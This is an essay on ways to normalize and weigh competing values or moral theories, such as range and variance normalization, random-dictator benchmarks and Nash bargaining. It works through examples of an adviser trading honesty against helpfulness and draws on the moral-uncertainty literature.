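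After normalization, a plan that keeps the promise scores 1 and a plan that breaks it scores 0. Money has a range of £100,000, so the money scores of two ordinary plans differ by at most £2,000/£100,000, or 0.02. If only one of the two plans keeps the promise, the promise therefore decides the choice as long as it has more than about 2% of the total weight. When the agent picks from ten random plans, the chance that all ten keep the promise or all ten break it is only about one in 500, so money almost always does little more than break ties between plans that keep the promise.

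A value with a low weight can still decide a choice if the difference D on that value is many times as large as the opposing difference d. Range normalization caps D at 1, so it can limit the influence of a theory with astronomically high stakes. But d can still be tiny, as it is in most choices for a value with rare extremes.

Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord call these two kinds of theory Bipolar and Outlier theories, and illustrate the problem with a woman named Sophie. She has 1% credence in an absolutist theory that forbids lying and 99% credence in a form of utilitarianism on which nothing can be better than ten billion happy lives or worse than ten billion lives of agony. A murderer is at her door, and she can save her family by lying.

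If a life of agony is as bad as a happy life is good, the utilitarian scale covers the equivalent of 20 billion lives. Saving a family of four moves Sophie up this scale by 4/20 billion, or 2 × 10⁻¹⁰. Lying moves her from the top of the absolutist scale to the bottom, a loss of 1. The expected gain from lying is 0.99 × 2 × 10⁻¹⁰, and the expected loss is 0.01 × 1, which is about 50 million times as large. According to range normalization, she should tell the murderer the truth. With 1% credence in absolutism, she could lie only to save more than about 202 million lives. Even with a credence of 0.000001%, she could not lie to save her family.

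Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord find this implausible enough to reject range normalization, although one of their formal definitions of equal say, based on a particular measure of distance, supports the rule. Lockhart's own version handles Sophie's case better. If she can only lie or tell the truth, each theory's full range is at stake, so lying wins by 0.99 to 0.01. But lying would win by the same margin if it only saved her family from a short wait.

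For component values, the strength of the objection depends on what the two-class value is. An agent might be willing to give up almost anything else to avoid telling a lie, in which case honesty should dominate. But a preference for replies with an even number of words also sorts options into two classes, and at equal weights range normalization would give it as much influence as honesty. The rule doesn't distinguish a strict principle from a trivial preference, so the weights would have to.

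### The incentive to exaggerate

Range normalization also rewards exaggeration. Suppose a government gives equal weight to incomes and forests, and must choose between a factory, a tourism scheme and a reservoir.

| Plan | Incomes | Forests | Total | Total if tourism scores 0 on incomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factory | 1.0 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Tourism | 0.6 | 1.0 | 1.6 | 1.0 |
| Reservoir | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

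Tourism wins if the scores are accurate. If the finance ministry supplies the scores for incomes and reports 0 for tourism instead of 0.6, the factory, which is the best plan for incomes, wins instead. The false report leaves the range unchanged, so the rule doesn't scale down the other scores to compensate. In range voting, a voter can do the same by giving every candidate above some threshold the top score and everyone else the bottom score. If all voters do this, range voting turns into approval voting, in which voters approve or disapprove of each candidate.

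Exaggeration can still lead to orderly outcomes. In *Manipulation of Preferences and Relative Utilitarianism*, Sobel analysed a game in which people report utility functions and relative utilitarianism divides goods among them based on those reports. The reported functions must be increasing and concave, which means that additional goods never become more valuable as a person gets more, so nobody can report a sudden jump from 0 to 1. Sobel proved that certain market outcomes are equilibria of this game, meaning that nobody can gain by changing only their own report. These outcomes are essentially the divisions that would result if everyone had the same income and traded at market prices, based on their true preferences.

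If a single agent holds both values, no separate parties report the scores. Tourism's score on incomes can then fall to 0 only if the value itself changes and the agent comes to regard tourism as no better for incomes than the reservoir. The incentive to misreport would therefore become a pressure on the agent to modify its own values.

Such a pressure could act on a learned value only if the agent normalized its values by range, or in some equivalent way, before combining them, and kept doing so as they changed. If it added raw utilities instead, larger numbers would increase a value's influence even if its scores were not pushed to extremes. Something would also have to favour changes that give the value more influence.

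The agent is unlikely to do this through its own deliberation. Its current total ranks tourism above the factory, so an agent that chooses by this total would reject a change that leads it to build the factory. It might accept the change if the incomes value alone controlled that decision. Shard theory suggests this could happen if the other values were inactive in that context. Even then, the agent would have to understand how its values combine and be able to alter them.

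Training could change the scores without any deliberation. Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever led to reward, but it does not reward a value's influence over decisions in itself. It would therefore move scores towards 0 and 1 only if more extreme scores led to choices that earned more reward.

### Values without a range

Some values have no best or worst outcome. Total utilitarianism, for example, sets no upper limit on how good a larger happy population could be. Range normalization can work even if no outcome reaches a value's limits. Brandl, for instance, sets the top of the scale at the smallest number that no utility exceeds, but he has to assume that the limits exist. Hausman's argument also requires bounded utilities, since every outcome on an unbounded scale is infinitely far from the top or the bottom.

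Imposing a very high limit doesn't solve this, because the higher the limit, the less the value matters in ordinary choices. If Sophie's version of utilitarianism had limits of ten trillion lives instead of ten billion, she would have to save about 202 billion lives to justify a lie. As the limits grow without bound, the normalized value of every finite difference shrinks towards zero, so an unbounded theory that could control almost every decision without normalization ends up with no influence.

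Armstrong partly solves this problem by computing the range over the policies available to the agent instead of over conceivable outcomes. A policy specifies what the agent would do in each situation it might encounter, and its score on a value is the expected utility of following it. If the agent has a finite number of policies, each with a finite expected utility, then there is a highest and a lowest score, so even total utilitarianism has a range. But Hausman's argument doesn't support this version, because the worst policy available to an agent may not lead to the worst outcome it can conceive of.

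The solution is partial because expected utilities can be infinite too. Suppose a policy has a 1/2 chance of creating two happy lives, a 1/4 chance of creating four, a 1/8 chance of creating eight, and so on without end. Each possibility adds one life to the expected total, so the total is infinite. Even when all expected utilities are finite, one policy with a tiny chance of a huge outcome can set the scale. If a policy has a one-in-a-trillion chance of creating 10³⁰ happy lives, its expected value is 10¹⁸ lives, and saving four people changes the normalized score by only about 4 × 10⁻¹⁸.

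A range over available policies also depends on the agent's abilities. Suppose the adviser gains access to a laboratory and could now help cure a disease. The range of helpfulness grows, so each ordinary piece of useful advice counts for less against honesty, even though the adviser's values haven't changed.

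## Giving every value the same variance

Range normalization uses only the two ends of each scale. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord prefer a rule that uses every option and scales each value so that its utilities have the same variance. For a value with utility function u, n options and a mean utility of ū, the variance is the average squared distance from the mean:

σ² = [(u(x₁) − ū)² + … + (u(xₙ) − ū)²] / n

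The normalized score of an option x is

û(x) = (u(x) − ū) / σ

The unit s is therefore the standard deviation σ, the square root of the variance. Dividing by the variance would not cancel the arbitrary multiplier, because multiplying u by 100 multiplies its variance by 10,000. Subtracting the mean is optional, as subtracting the minimum was. Subtracting the mean and then dividing by σ gives z-scores, which statisticians use to compare quantities measured in different units.

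In the adviser example, honesty has a mean of 0.4 and a standard deviation of 0.490, and helpfulness has a mean of 2.4 and a standard deviation of 3.826. Dividing each value by its standard deviation, without subtracting the means, gives reply A a score of 1/0.490 + 1/3.826 = 2.30 and reply B a score of 10/3.826 = 2.61. The adviser now picks the useful falsehood, whereas it picked the truthful reply under range normalization.

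*Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* introduces two more rules of this kind, and both also pick B. One divides by the mean absolute difference, the average gap in utility between two different options. The other divides by the mean absolute deviation from the median, the average distance between an option's utility and the middle one.

| Unit | Honesty | Helpfulness | r | Total for A | Total for B |
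|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Range | 1 | 10 | 0.100 | 1.10 | 1.00 |
| Standard deviation | 0.490 | 3.826 | 0.128 | 2.30 | 2.61 |
| Mean absolute difference | 0.6 | 4.2 | 0.143 | 1.90 | 2.38 |
| Mean absolute deviation from the median | 0.4 | 2.2 | 0.182 | 2.95 | 4.55 |

Reply B wins whenever r is above 1/9 (about 0.111). B alone extends the range of helpfulness to 10, but the other four replies are within one point of each other, which lowers the averages. Helpfulness therefore gets a smaller unit relative to its range than honesty does, which gives it more influence.

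The result under variance normalization is fairly close. A would win again if honesty had more than about 1.15 times the weight of helpfulness. B's usefulness now affects the result, which it didn't under range normalization. B ties with A if it is four times as useful and wins if it is any more useful.

### Rare extremes and rare categories

The agent with 1,000 plans, half of which keep a promise, shows how far the new rules correct range normalization's bias against values with rare extremes. Assume that the ordinary plans are evenly spread between £49,000 and £51,000, and that one of the other two plans leaves the agent with nothing and the other with £100,000. The standard deviation of money is then about £2,309, and that of the promise is 0.5. Keeping the promise is therefore worth 1/0.5 = 2, while the largest difference in money between two ordinary plans is worth £2,000/£2,309, or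 0.87.

The promise now needs about 30% of the total weight to decide every choice between an ordinary plan that keeps it and one that breaks it, up from about 2% under range normalization. But the two extreme plans still produce about 94% of the variance of money, because squaring magnifies large distances. The other two rules don't square anything, so they reduce the influence of the extreme plans further. The largest difference in money between ordinary plans counts for 2.3 under the mean absolute difference and 3.3 under the median rule, while the promise counts for 2 under both.

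Sophie's case, with 1% credence in the ban on lying and four lives at stake, is harder to fix. Suppose half of all options involve a lie, and utilitarianism rates all options as equal except for a small fraction split evenly between the top and bottom of its scale. Lying then wins only if the standard deviation of the utilitarian scale is below 198 lives, which means that fewer than about one option in 2.5 quadrillion can be extreme. Under the median rule, the threshold is one in 50 million. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord use Sophie's case to argue against range normalization, but variance normalization also favors not lying unless extreme options are extraordinarily rare.

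Variance normalization also makes rare categories more important. If a fraction q of the options falls into one of two classes, the gap between the classes after normalization is

1 / √(q(1 − q))

If a value only sorts options into two classes, setting its variance to 1 makes the gap between the classes 2 for an even split and about 10 if one option in a hundred falls into the smaller class. In the second case, the mean absolute difference raises the gap to about 50, and the median rule raises it to 100. A high penalty for rare acts may seem right for murder, but a mild dislike of replies with exactly 17 words would also gain influence if few replies had 17 words.

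### Influence as distance from indifference

Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord accept that intuitions about cases don't settle which of the three new rules is best, so they look for a precise definition of equal say.

A theory that rates all options equally can't affect any decision. If we multiply another theory's utilities by smaller and smaller positive numbers, it gets closer to indifference and loses influence. This suggests measuring a theory's influence by its distance from indifference. The three philosophers imagine that every theory starts out indifferent and has the same amount of credit to spend on moving the options' utilities apart.

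The distance here is the straight-line distance between two points on a graph. With two options, a theory that gives them utilities of 4 and 1 is the point (4, 1). All indifferent theories lie on the diagonal line where the two utilities are equal. The nearest point on that line is (2.5, 2.5), at a distance of √(1.5² + 1.5²), or about 2.12. With n options, the graph has n dimensions, and the nearest indifferent theory gives every option the original theory's mean utility.

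For n options, this distance is √n times the standard deviation, because the distance uses the sum of the squares and the standard deviation uses their average. The paper claims that the two are equal, but in the example the standard deviation is 1.5 and the distance is √2 times as large. The conclusion still holds because all theories are compared on the same n options, so they have equal distances exactly when they have equal standard deviations. The factor would matter only if someone averaged the distances over option sets of different sizes.

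The conclusion depends on how we measure distance. Euclidean (straight-line) distance squares the differences, adds them and takes the square root. One could instead add the absolute differences or take only the largest. Each of these measures leads to a rule already described, as the adviser's values show.

| Measure of distance | Distance for honesty | Distance for helpfulness | Unit it supports | Choice |
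|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of absolute differences | 2 | 11 | Mean absolute deviation from the median | B |
| Euclidean | 1.10 | 8.56 | Standard deviation | B |
| Largest difference | 0.5 | 5 | Range | A |

The median minimizes the sum of absolute differences from a set of utilities. The midpoint between the best and worst utilities minimizes the largest difference, which is then half the range.

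Infinitely many measures lie between these, because one can raise the differences to any power from 1 upwards, add them, and take the corresponding root. A power of 2 gives Euclidean distance, and very high powers approach the largest difference. For the adviser, a power of 4 still selects B, but a power of 5 selects A. Under this argument, whether the adviser should lie therefore depends on which power is chosen.

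### Why Euclidean distance?

Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord point out that Euclidean distance is the only measure in this family that treats all directions alike, so rotating the space leaves every distance unchanged. They concede that the choice may come down to mathematical taste.

Durand, Kloeckner and colleagues (2015) seem to offer firmer support in *Geometry on the Utility Space*. They wanted a neutral way to draw voters' preferences at random, so they needed to measure distances between preferences. They treated utility functions that differ only by a stretch and a shift as the same point. One can picture the resulting space by giving every utility function a minimum of −1 and a maximum of 1, which for three options places the points along six edges of a cube. One can also make the utilities add up to 0 and their squares add up to 1, which places the points on a circle for three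 options, or on a sphere for more. Any distance inherited from the surrounding space depends on which picture one uses.

There is a proof that if the options are interchangeable in advance, and the distance respects the natural geometry of the space, only a sphere is suitable as the set of normalized utility functions. All utility functions on this sphere have the same mean and variance.

But the theorem covers only Riemannian metrics, which behave like Euclidean distance over very short stretches. This assumption excludes the sum of absolute differences and the largest difference. The theorem also concerns distances between sets of preferences, whereas giving values equal say requires the distance between a set of preferences and indifference. Durand and colleagues treat the size of a utility function as meaningless throughout. Their result makes variance normalization a natural way to map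 possible preferences, but it doesn't show that equal variance means equal influence.

Requiring options to be interchangeable suits an election, where a fair method shouldn't favour any candidate in advance. Durand and colleagues set aside cases where the options have a natural structure, such as amounts of money. An adviser's replies have a good deal of structure, since many come in both truthful and false versions.

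Distance also differs from influence because it counts every option equally, including options that could never win. The adviser will never choose C, D or E, yet their scores help determine the units for honesty and helpfulness. A direct definition of influence would be based on how often a value changes the decision and how much the chosen option's score on that value rises as a result.

### Influence as voting power

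In voting theory, a voter's power is the probability that her vote decides the election, assuming all possible combinations of the other votes are equally likely. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord extend this idea to theories. Because credences can be any size, they consider what happens when a theory's credence rises slightly and it is completely uncertain how the rest of the credence is divided.

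For component values, let S(x) be an option's total from the existing mixture of values, and suppose we give a value u a small extra weight p and reduce the mixture's weight to 1 − p. Say the mixture ranks y above x by a gap of g = S(y) − S(x), while u ranks x above y by d = u(x) − u(y). The extra weight reverses the ranking if

p·d > (1 − p)·g

For small p, this means g must be smaller than about p·d. If we know almost nothing about the mixture, very small gaps are all about equally likely, so the probability that g falls below p·d is proportional to d. A value with a difference of 9 between two options is therefore nine times as likely to reverse their ranking as a value with a difference of 1.

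Averaging over all pairs of options gives the value's overall chance of being decisive. This chance is proportional to the average size of d, the mean absolute difference. For every value to have an equal chance of changing the decision, all values must have the same mean absolute difference.

But being decisive matters more in some choices than others. A utilitarian cares far more about getting her way over a million deaths than over a pinprick. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord therefore prefer to multiply the chance of reversing a ranking by the gain from doing so. The chance is proportional to d and the gain is d, where d is the difference in value between the two options, so the expected gain is proportional to d². A difference of 9 counts 81 times as much as a difference of 1. The average of d² over all pairs, including pairs of an option with itself, is twice the variance, so equal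 expected gains require equal variances.

The proof needs several assumptions about what we don't know:

- The probabilities for the mixture's totals are smooth, so exact ties have no chance of occurring.
- A small extra weight has only a proportionally small chance of changing the decision, and this proportion has a finite average across decisions.
- Relabelling the options doesn't change any probabilities, so the mixture is no more likely to favour one option than another.
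- No range of possible totals has a probability of zero.
- Whether one option is available in a decision doesn't depend on which others are available.

Smoothness also reduces the proof to comparisons between two options. The chance that a tiny weight changes a choice between two closely matched options is proportional to p. For three options it is proportional to p², which becomes negligible by comparison.

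The argument for variance compares one value's expected gain with another's. This comparison needs a common unit for gains, which normalization was supposed to provide. The three philosophers require that the same scale be used to measure the gains and to make the decision. This requirement is enough to single out variance normalization, but it shows only that the rule is consistent with its own measure of gain, not that the values gain equally in any sense we could check without the rule. The argument for the mean absolute difference avoids this problem because a probability has no arbitrary unit.

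### Values that grew up in the same agent

The assumptions of ignorance are reasonable for someone designing a rule before she knows which theories it will combine. They fit the adviser badly because it has only two values and both are known.

Honesty and helpfulness have very unequal power in this decision, even though they have equal voting power according to the theorem. If the adviser starts with honesty alone, replies A and C tie for first place, and any weight on helpfulness, however small, breaks the tie in favour of A. If it starts with helpfulness alone, B is far ahead, and a small weight on honesty doesn't change the choice. Even after variance normalization, honesty needs about 54% of the total weight before the adviser chooses A over B.

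A defender could reply that voting power is supposed to ignore such details. A constitution can give all voters equal power even if one of them always loses because she disagrees with everyone else. This is a good reply if someone must choose a scale before knowing what the agent will value or which decisions it will face. It is weaker once they know both, because they could then measure each value's actual influence.

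The assumption about available options is also doubtful. An adviser tends to have a tempting lie available when the truth is unwelcome, so very helpful falsehoods appear alongside unhelpful truths more often than chance would predict. Training can also make the values themselves correlated. And if shard theory is right, a learned value is active only in certain contexts, where it regularly competes with the same other values. The friendship-shard, for example, would often compete with a wish to finish work and hardly ever with a fear of heights. The relevant measure would then be how closely matched the options are when those values compete.

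### Resistance to exaggeration

Exaggerating a value's scores by moving the middling ones to 0 or 1 works under range normalization. But it also increases the value's variance, so variance normalization shrinks all of that value's scores.

The reasoning about voting power explains when this penalty is large enough to make honesty the best policy. Suppose that someone reports utilities v when the true utilities are u. The chance of reversing a ranking is proportional to the reported difference between the two options, but the gain is the true difference. The expected gain is therefore proportional to the average over all pairs of

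(v(x) − v(y))·(u(x) − u(y))

This average is twice the covariance of v and u, a measure of how closely the two move together. If the rule fixes the variance of v, the covariance is largest when v is a stretched or shifted copy of u, so the best report is the truthful one. If the rule fixes the range, the best report scores every option above the true average 1 and every option below it 0, as in approval voting. If the rule fixes the mean absolute deviation from the median, the best report puts all the emphasis on the option whose true utility is furthest from the average.

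The result for variance holds only if the person reporting agrees with the rule about how likely each option is to be in contention. The calculation above weights all pairs equally, but unequal probabilities work the same way if the rule uses them to compute the variance. Abram Demski, an AI alignment researcher, describes variance normalization as strategy-proof if all participants assign the same probabilities to the outcomes.

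Without that condition, a party can still gain by exaggerating. In the earlier example of the government's three plans, tourism beats the factory by 3.91 to 3.66 under variance normalization when all the scores are true. If the finance ministry reports tourism's score on incomes as 0 instead of 0.6, the standard deviation of incomes rises from 0.411 to 0.471, and the rule shrinks all the income scores by about 13%. Even so, the factory wins by 3.35 to 2.45. The lie works because the ministry knows that the reservoir has no chance, so it only has to widen the gap between the other two plans.

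*Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* (2020) derives variance normalization from a different kind of strategic behaviour. It starts from Nash voting, a game in which each theory chooses the votes that serve it best. If the theories instead choose only the multiplier and constant for their utilities, a form of variance normalization results under certain assumptions. Unlike the finance ministry, the theories in this version can't misreport the shape of their preferences. The paper also applies the rule to agents that make a series of decisions, which earlier work had not done, and its derivation suggests using the expected variance across time steps.

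Demski reports that Jameson Quinn, a voting theorist, warned him strongly against variance normalization. Quinn argued that voters in real elections have very different beliefs, and that variance normalization then encourages particularly bad strategic voting compared with other normalizations. He also argued that resistance to strategy matters only as a means to good outcomes for the voters. Demski admits that he didn't fully understand Quinn's reasons, and he doesn't give the argument behind the warning. But he came away thinking that range normalization is probably better in practice, since approval voting is a fairly good system even when everyone votes strategically.

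Quinn's point about beliefs is less of a problem for a single agent, because all of its values draw on the same beliefs about what will happen. The kind of knowledge that the finance ministry exploited is more of a problem, because if training adjusts an agent's values while they compete, it adjusts each value to the specific values it competes with. Under variance normalization, a value would gain no influence by exaggerating every difference between options. But it could gain influence by developing large differences between options that are often closely matched and becoming indifferent between the rest. As with range normalization, this would happen only if the resulting choices earned more reward.

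### Replies since 2020

The philosophical case for variance normalization appeared twice in 2020, in the paper and in MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord's book *Moral Uncertainty*, which bases much of its fourth chapter on the paper. Critics have published objections to both the decisions that variance normalization leads to and the principle of equal say.

In *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory*, Gustafsson (2022) describes a case in which variance normalization leads a person to a plan that is worse according to every theory she takes seriously. She has a credence of 1/2 in each of two theories and is about to read an argument that will raise her credence in one of them to, say, 0.6. If the argument supports the first theory, she will face a choice between an option worth 5 on that theory and 1 on the other, and an option worth 4 on both. If it supports the second theory, she will face the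 same choice with the theories swapped.

With only two options, variance normalization makes the difference between them equally large on every theory, so the theory with the higher credence determines her choice. She therefore takes the option worth 5 on the theory that the argument supports, whichever theory that is. Before she reads the argument, this plan has an expected value of 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 1 = 3.4 on each theory, whereas always taking the other option would be worth 4. Gustafsson also constructs a more complicated case in which the stakes don't depend on what she learns.

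This can happen to component values even if the agent learns nothing. Suppose honesty has 60% of the weight in one context and helpfulness has 60% in another, as might happen if learned values are more active in some contexts than others. If the agent meets the two contexts equally often, and the options have the same numbers as in Gustafsson's case, each value scores 5 half the time and 1 half the time, for an average of 3, when both could have averaged 4.

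The objection applies to agents that rescale their values for each decision. Baker (2024), in *Expected Choiceworthiness and Fanaticism*, notes that the book tentatively defends this version, whereas the paper prefers one scale for all decisions. Gustafsson accepts that a person who keeps the exchange rates between theories fixed and maximizes expected value never follows such a dominated plan. But he objects that, for unbounded theories such as total utilitarianism, the variance over all possible options may be undefined. The paper's remedy is to give each option a probability, but he considers the proposed source of these probabilities implausible.

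Probabilities do help with some unbounded values. Suppose one option has a probability of 1/2 and a utility of 1, the next has a probability of 1/4 and a utility of 2, the next 1/8 and 3, and so on without end. Range normalization fails because there is no best option, but the variance is 2. If the utilities instead double at each step, the variance is infinite, and variance normalization fails too.

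Baker's own objection is that normalization gives views held with equal credence equal influence, regardless of how much is at stake on each. He imagines a person with equal credence in Peter Singer's demanding view of what we owe to the poor and in Dudeism, a self-styled religion based on the film *The Big Lebowski* that teaches people to take it easy. Intuitively, she should devote much more of her time and money to helping others than to bowling, because far more is at stake on Singer's view. Baker concludes that normalization prevents high-stakes theories from dominating only by making the method insensitive to real differences in stakes.

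Baker's claim is too strong for a version with one fixed scale, because a theory can then have much more at stake in some decisions than in others. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord prefer a fixed scale partly for this reason. But Baker is right about overall stakes, since neither version allows Singer's view to have more at stake than Dudeism across all decisions taken together.

An agent that cares about both famine relief and bowling can avoid the problem Baker's person faces, because its weights aren't credences. They can reflect how much it cares about each, so famine relief could have a thousand times the weight of bowling. Variance normalization would give that ratio a definite meaning, but something else would have to determine its size.

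## Measuring each value from a reference point

Range and variance describe how a value's scores spread over the whole option set. Another family of rules picks two points on each value's scale, a benchmark and a target, and makes the distance between them the same for every value:

s = u(target) − u(benchmark)

The target is usually the best option for that value, so s measures how much the value could gain over the benchmark. People have proposed at least four benchmarks: a random policy, the best policy for a randomly chosen value, a comparison on which all the values agree, and whatever would happen by default.

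### A random policy

A value's mean score, ū, is its expected score when the agent picks at random. Mean-to-best scaling uses the unit s = max u − ū, and worst-to-mean scaling uses s = ū − min u. In *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, Armstrong finds mean-to-best the most appealing of the rules he studied, because moving the outcome from random to best is more or less the job of an agent with one utility function. He sees no such meaning in the distance from complete disaster to a random policy.

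Both rules first came up in objections to range normalization. Sen's alternative to the zero-one rule makes the scores add up to 1. This is worst-to-mean scaling with the unit multiplied by the number of options. The philosopher Andrew Sepielli asked Lockhart why he equalized the maximum and minimum rather than, say, the mean and the maximum. The two rules lead the adviser to opposite choices.

| Unit | Honesty | Helpfulness | r | Total for A | Total for B |
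|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean to best | 0.6 | 7.6 | 0.079 | 1.80 | 1.32 |
| Worst to mean | 0.4 | 2.4 | 0.167 | 2.92 | 4.17 |

Helpfulness has one very high score and four low ones, so its mean is far from its best score and close to its worst. Mean-to-best scaling therefore gives it a large unit and little influence, and worst-to-mean scaling does the reverse.

Mean-to-best scaling can give a value and its opposite different weights. Suppose an agent cares equally about helpfulness and unhelpfulness, and each unhelpfulness score is the helpfulness score with a minus sign. The two values should cancel out. But the best score for unhelpfulness is 0 and its mean is −2.4, so its mean-to-best unit is 2.4, compared with 7.6 for helpfulness. Each point of unhelpfulness then counts more than three times as much, and the agent gives a useless reply. Under worst-to-mean scaling, it gives the most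 useful one. Range and variance normalization treat the two values alike.

Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord reject both rules for this reason, unless someone can explain why rare, extremely good outcomes should count differently from rare, extremely bad ones. Armstrong's remark about the job of an agent suggests an explanation. If almost any policy would satisfy a value, optimizing for it would raise its score only slightly, so each point must count for more to give that value the same stake as the others. But the effect can be drastic. If a value rates one option in 1,000 at −1 and the rest at 0, its mean-to-best unit is 0.001, and the bad option is 1,000 units below the rest. If that option scores +1 instead, it is only about 1 unit above the rest. Giving the bad option so much weight may be appropriate for a fear of nuclear accidents, but a dislike of one particular typeface would get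 the same weight if it had the same scores.

A random policy can also pick options that nobody would choose. Suppose the adviser could also give a harmful falsehood that scores 0 on honesty and −100 on helpfulness. Under worst-to-mean scaling, r falls from 0.167 to 0.004, and the adviser switches from B to A because of a reply it would never give. The mean also depends on how one counts policies, since adding a second copy of an option shifts it.

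### A random dictator

A commenter on Armstrong's post suggested replacing the random policy with the preferred policy of a random theory. Armstrong worked out a rule of this kind in *Best utility normalisation method to date?* (2019). His benchmark is a "random dictator": a lottery picks one value, and the agent does whatever that value likes best. If πᵢ is the favourite policy of value i, and there are n equally weighted values, then

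sᵢ = uᵢ(πᵢ) − [uᵢ(π₁) + … + uᵢ(πₙ)] / n

The lottery never leads to an option that all the values reject, and copying an option doesn't affect the lottery. Unlike range or variance normalization, however, the rule can't set the unit for one value without information about the others.

With two equally weighted values, the two favourites always tie. Let a be the favourite of u, and b the favourite of v. The dictator picks each half the time, so the units are

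s_u = u(a) − [u(a) + u(b)]/2 = [u(a) − u(b)]/2

s_v = v(b) − [v(a) + v(b)]/2 = [v(b) − v(a)]/2

Moving from b to a gains u(a) − u(b) on the first value, which is exactly 2 units, and loses v(b) − v(a) on the second, which is also 2 units. A third option beats both favourites if it preserves more than half of what is in dispute, on average. (Unequal weights break the tie, but the rule then counts the larger weight twice.)

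A and C tie on the adviser's honesty scale, so suppose we break the tie in favor of A, the more useful of the two. The units are then 0.5 for honesty and 4.5 for helpfulness, r is exactly 1/9, and A and B both total 2.22. An added half-truth that scores 0.5 on honesty would win if it scored more than 5.5 on helpfulness, halfway between A's and B's scores.

Honesty could do better by picking C. It loses nothing by doing so, but the random dictator becomes worse for helpfulness, whose unit rises to 5. Now r is 1/10 and A wins outright. One commenter foresaw that values might manoeuvre like this if they can choose which action they submit to the lottery, giving up a little of their own utility to damage the other values' positions.

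Another commenter worried that a random dictator never selects an option that is everybody's second choice. A reply shows that an agent using the random dictator only as a benchmark can still choose such an option. Suppose each of n values gives 1 to its own favourite, 1/2 to a shared compromise and 0 to everything else. All the values have the same unit, so scaling doesn't change which option has the highest total. Before scaling, each favourite totals 1 and the compromise totals n/2, so the agent chooses the compromise when there are three or more values.

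The formula fails if the random dictator is already optimal for some value, because that value's unit is then zero. Armstrong accepts that the agent must then consider only policies that are best for that value, and use the other values to choose among them. He points out that the best policy for each value is still available. But this restriction can rule out every compromise. If A and B both have an even number of words, and the adviser also prefers even numbers, however slightly, it must reject an excellent half-truth with an odd number of words.

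Benchmarks that rely on expected utilities also depend on what the agent believes when it sets the scale. A commenter explained to Armstrong what could happen if an agent normalizes total utilitarianism while unsure how many lives the universe can support. The agent will put nearly all its effort into total utilitarianism if the universe turns out much larger than expected, and almost none if it turns out much smaller. Armstrong, who left the problem open, considered using a separate unit for each possible size, which would give total utilitarianism less weight in large universes and more in small ones.

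### A comparison on which the values agree

Another way to set the scale is to pick one comparison and assume that it is equally important under every value. If the comparison is between x and y, the unit is s = u(y) − u(x). A commenter on Armstrong's earlier post proposed giving one dollar the same value under every theory. One advantage is that the agent's behaviour doesn't depend on the best and worst things it could conceivably do. The commenter answered the objection that a dollar reflects a theory only close to the status quo by observing that most real decisions also concern small changes.

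The commenter noticed a stranger defect in the dollar rule, which favors goals that already get more money. Suppose a government gives incomes 60% of the weight and forests 40%, and the utility of each is the logarithm of the money spent on it. If a goal receives m dollars, one more dollar adds about 1/m to its utility, so the rule uses 1/m as the unit. Dividing by 1/m multiplies the goal's utility by m, so the best division of the budget is proportional to weight times current spending. Starting from equal spending, the government moves to 60% for incomes. If it keeps recomputing the units, that share rises to 69%, then 77%, and reaches 98% after ten rounds. The commenter concluded that the rule was unsuitable for moral uncertainty but still seemed reasonable for value learning, where a system tries to infer what someone wants.

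An anchor also fails for any value it doesn't affect. Suppose a dollar's worth of editing raises the adviser's helpfulness by 0.1 and its honesty by a small amount e. The units are 0.1 and e, so r = e/0.1 = 10e. The adviser picks A if e is below about 0.011. As e approaches zero, honesty's scale grows without limit, and the adviser won't accept the slightest dishonesty for any amount of usefulness.

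The commenter saw this problem and suggested anchoring on a small slice of everything one owns, so that some of it would matter under each theory. They were also less worried about giving a high weight to a theory with nothing to gain, since acting on it would hopefully require no resources. This helps somewhat when the agent is dividing up a budget, but it doesn't help the adviser, because honesty constrains what the adviser says.

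Jacob Ross and Sepielli, writing on moral uncertainty, both proposed using a comparison on which two theories agree to set the relative scale of the theories for all other comparisons. But two theories may agree on several comparisons that imply different scales, as average and total utilitarianism do for different population sizes.

The choice of anchor can greatly change the result. Suppose someone is evenly split between the view that a human life is worth as much as a chicken's and the view that it is worth a million times as much. If a human life counts as 1 on both views, a chicken's life is worth about 0.5 on average, so humans are worth about twice as much as chickens. If a chicken's life counts as 1 on both views instead, humans are worth about 500,000 times as much.

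*Intertheoretic value comparison* more modestly proposes comparing only theories that share principles strong enough to support the comparison. Two forms of utilitarianism might qualify. Honesty and helpfulness probably don't, because they aren't rival accounts of the same thing. Rival theories can each include a claim about how much a life matters, and those claims might match. A dollar can buy some honesty and some helpfulness, but treating those purchases as equally important assumes the exchange rate that the anchor was supposed to supply.

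### A default

The benchmark can also be a default, such as the status quo or the outcome if the agent does nothing. The unit is then u(best) − u(default). The result for the adviser depends on which reply is the default.

| Default | Unit for honesty | Unit for helpfulness | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 9 | A |
| B | 1 | 0 | B |
| C | 0 | 10 | A |
| D | 1 | 9 | A and B tie |
| E | 1 | 10 | A |

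If the default is already the best option for one value, that value has a unit of zero and complete priority, so no gain in the other values can outweigh any loss in it. This happens when the default is A, B or C.

John Nash's bargaining solution, published in 1950, uses a default but doesn't require anybody to choose units. It considers only options that are at least as good as the default d on every value, and picks the one with the largest product of gains:

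N(x) = [u₁(x) − u₁(d)] · [u₂(x) − u₂(d)] · …

Multiplying all the helpfulness numbers by 100 makes every product 100 times larger, so the ranking doesn't change. The ranking now depends on the choice of default instead of the choice of unit. With E as the default, A has a product of 1 × 1 = 1 and B has a product of 0 × 10 = 0, so the adviser picks A. Suppose the five replies keep their scores, but the default is instead a more blatant falsehood that is just as useless as E and scores −1 on honesty. Now A has 2 × 1 = 2 and B has 1 × 10 = 10, so the adviser picks B.

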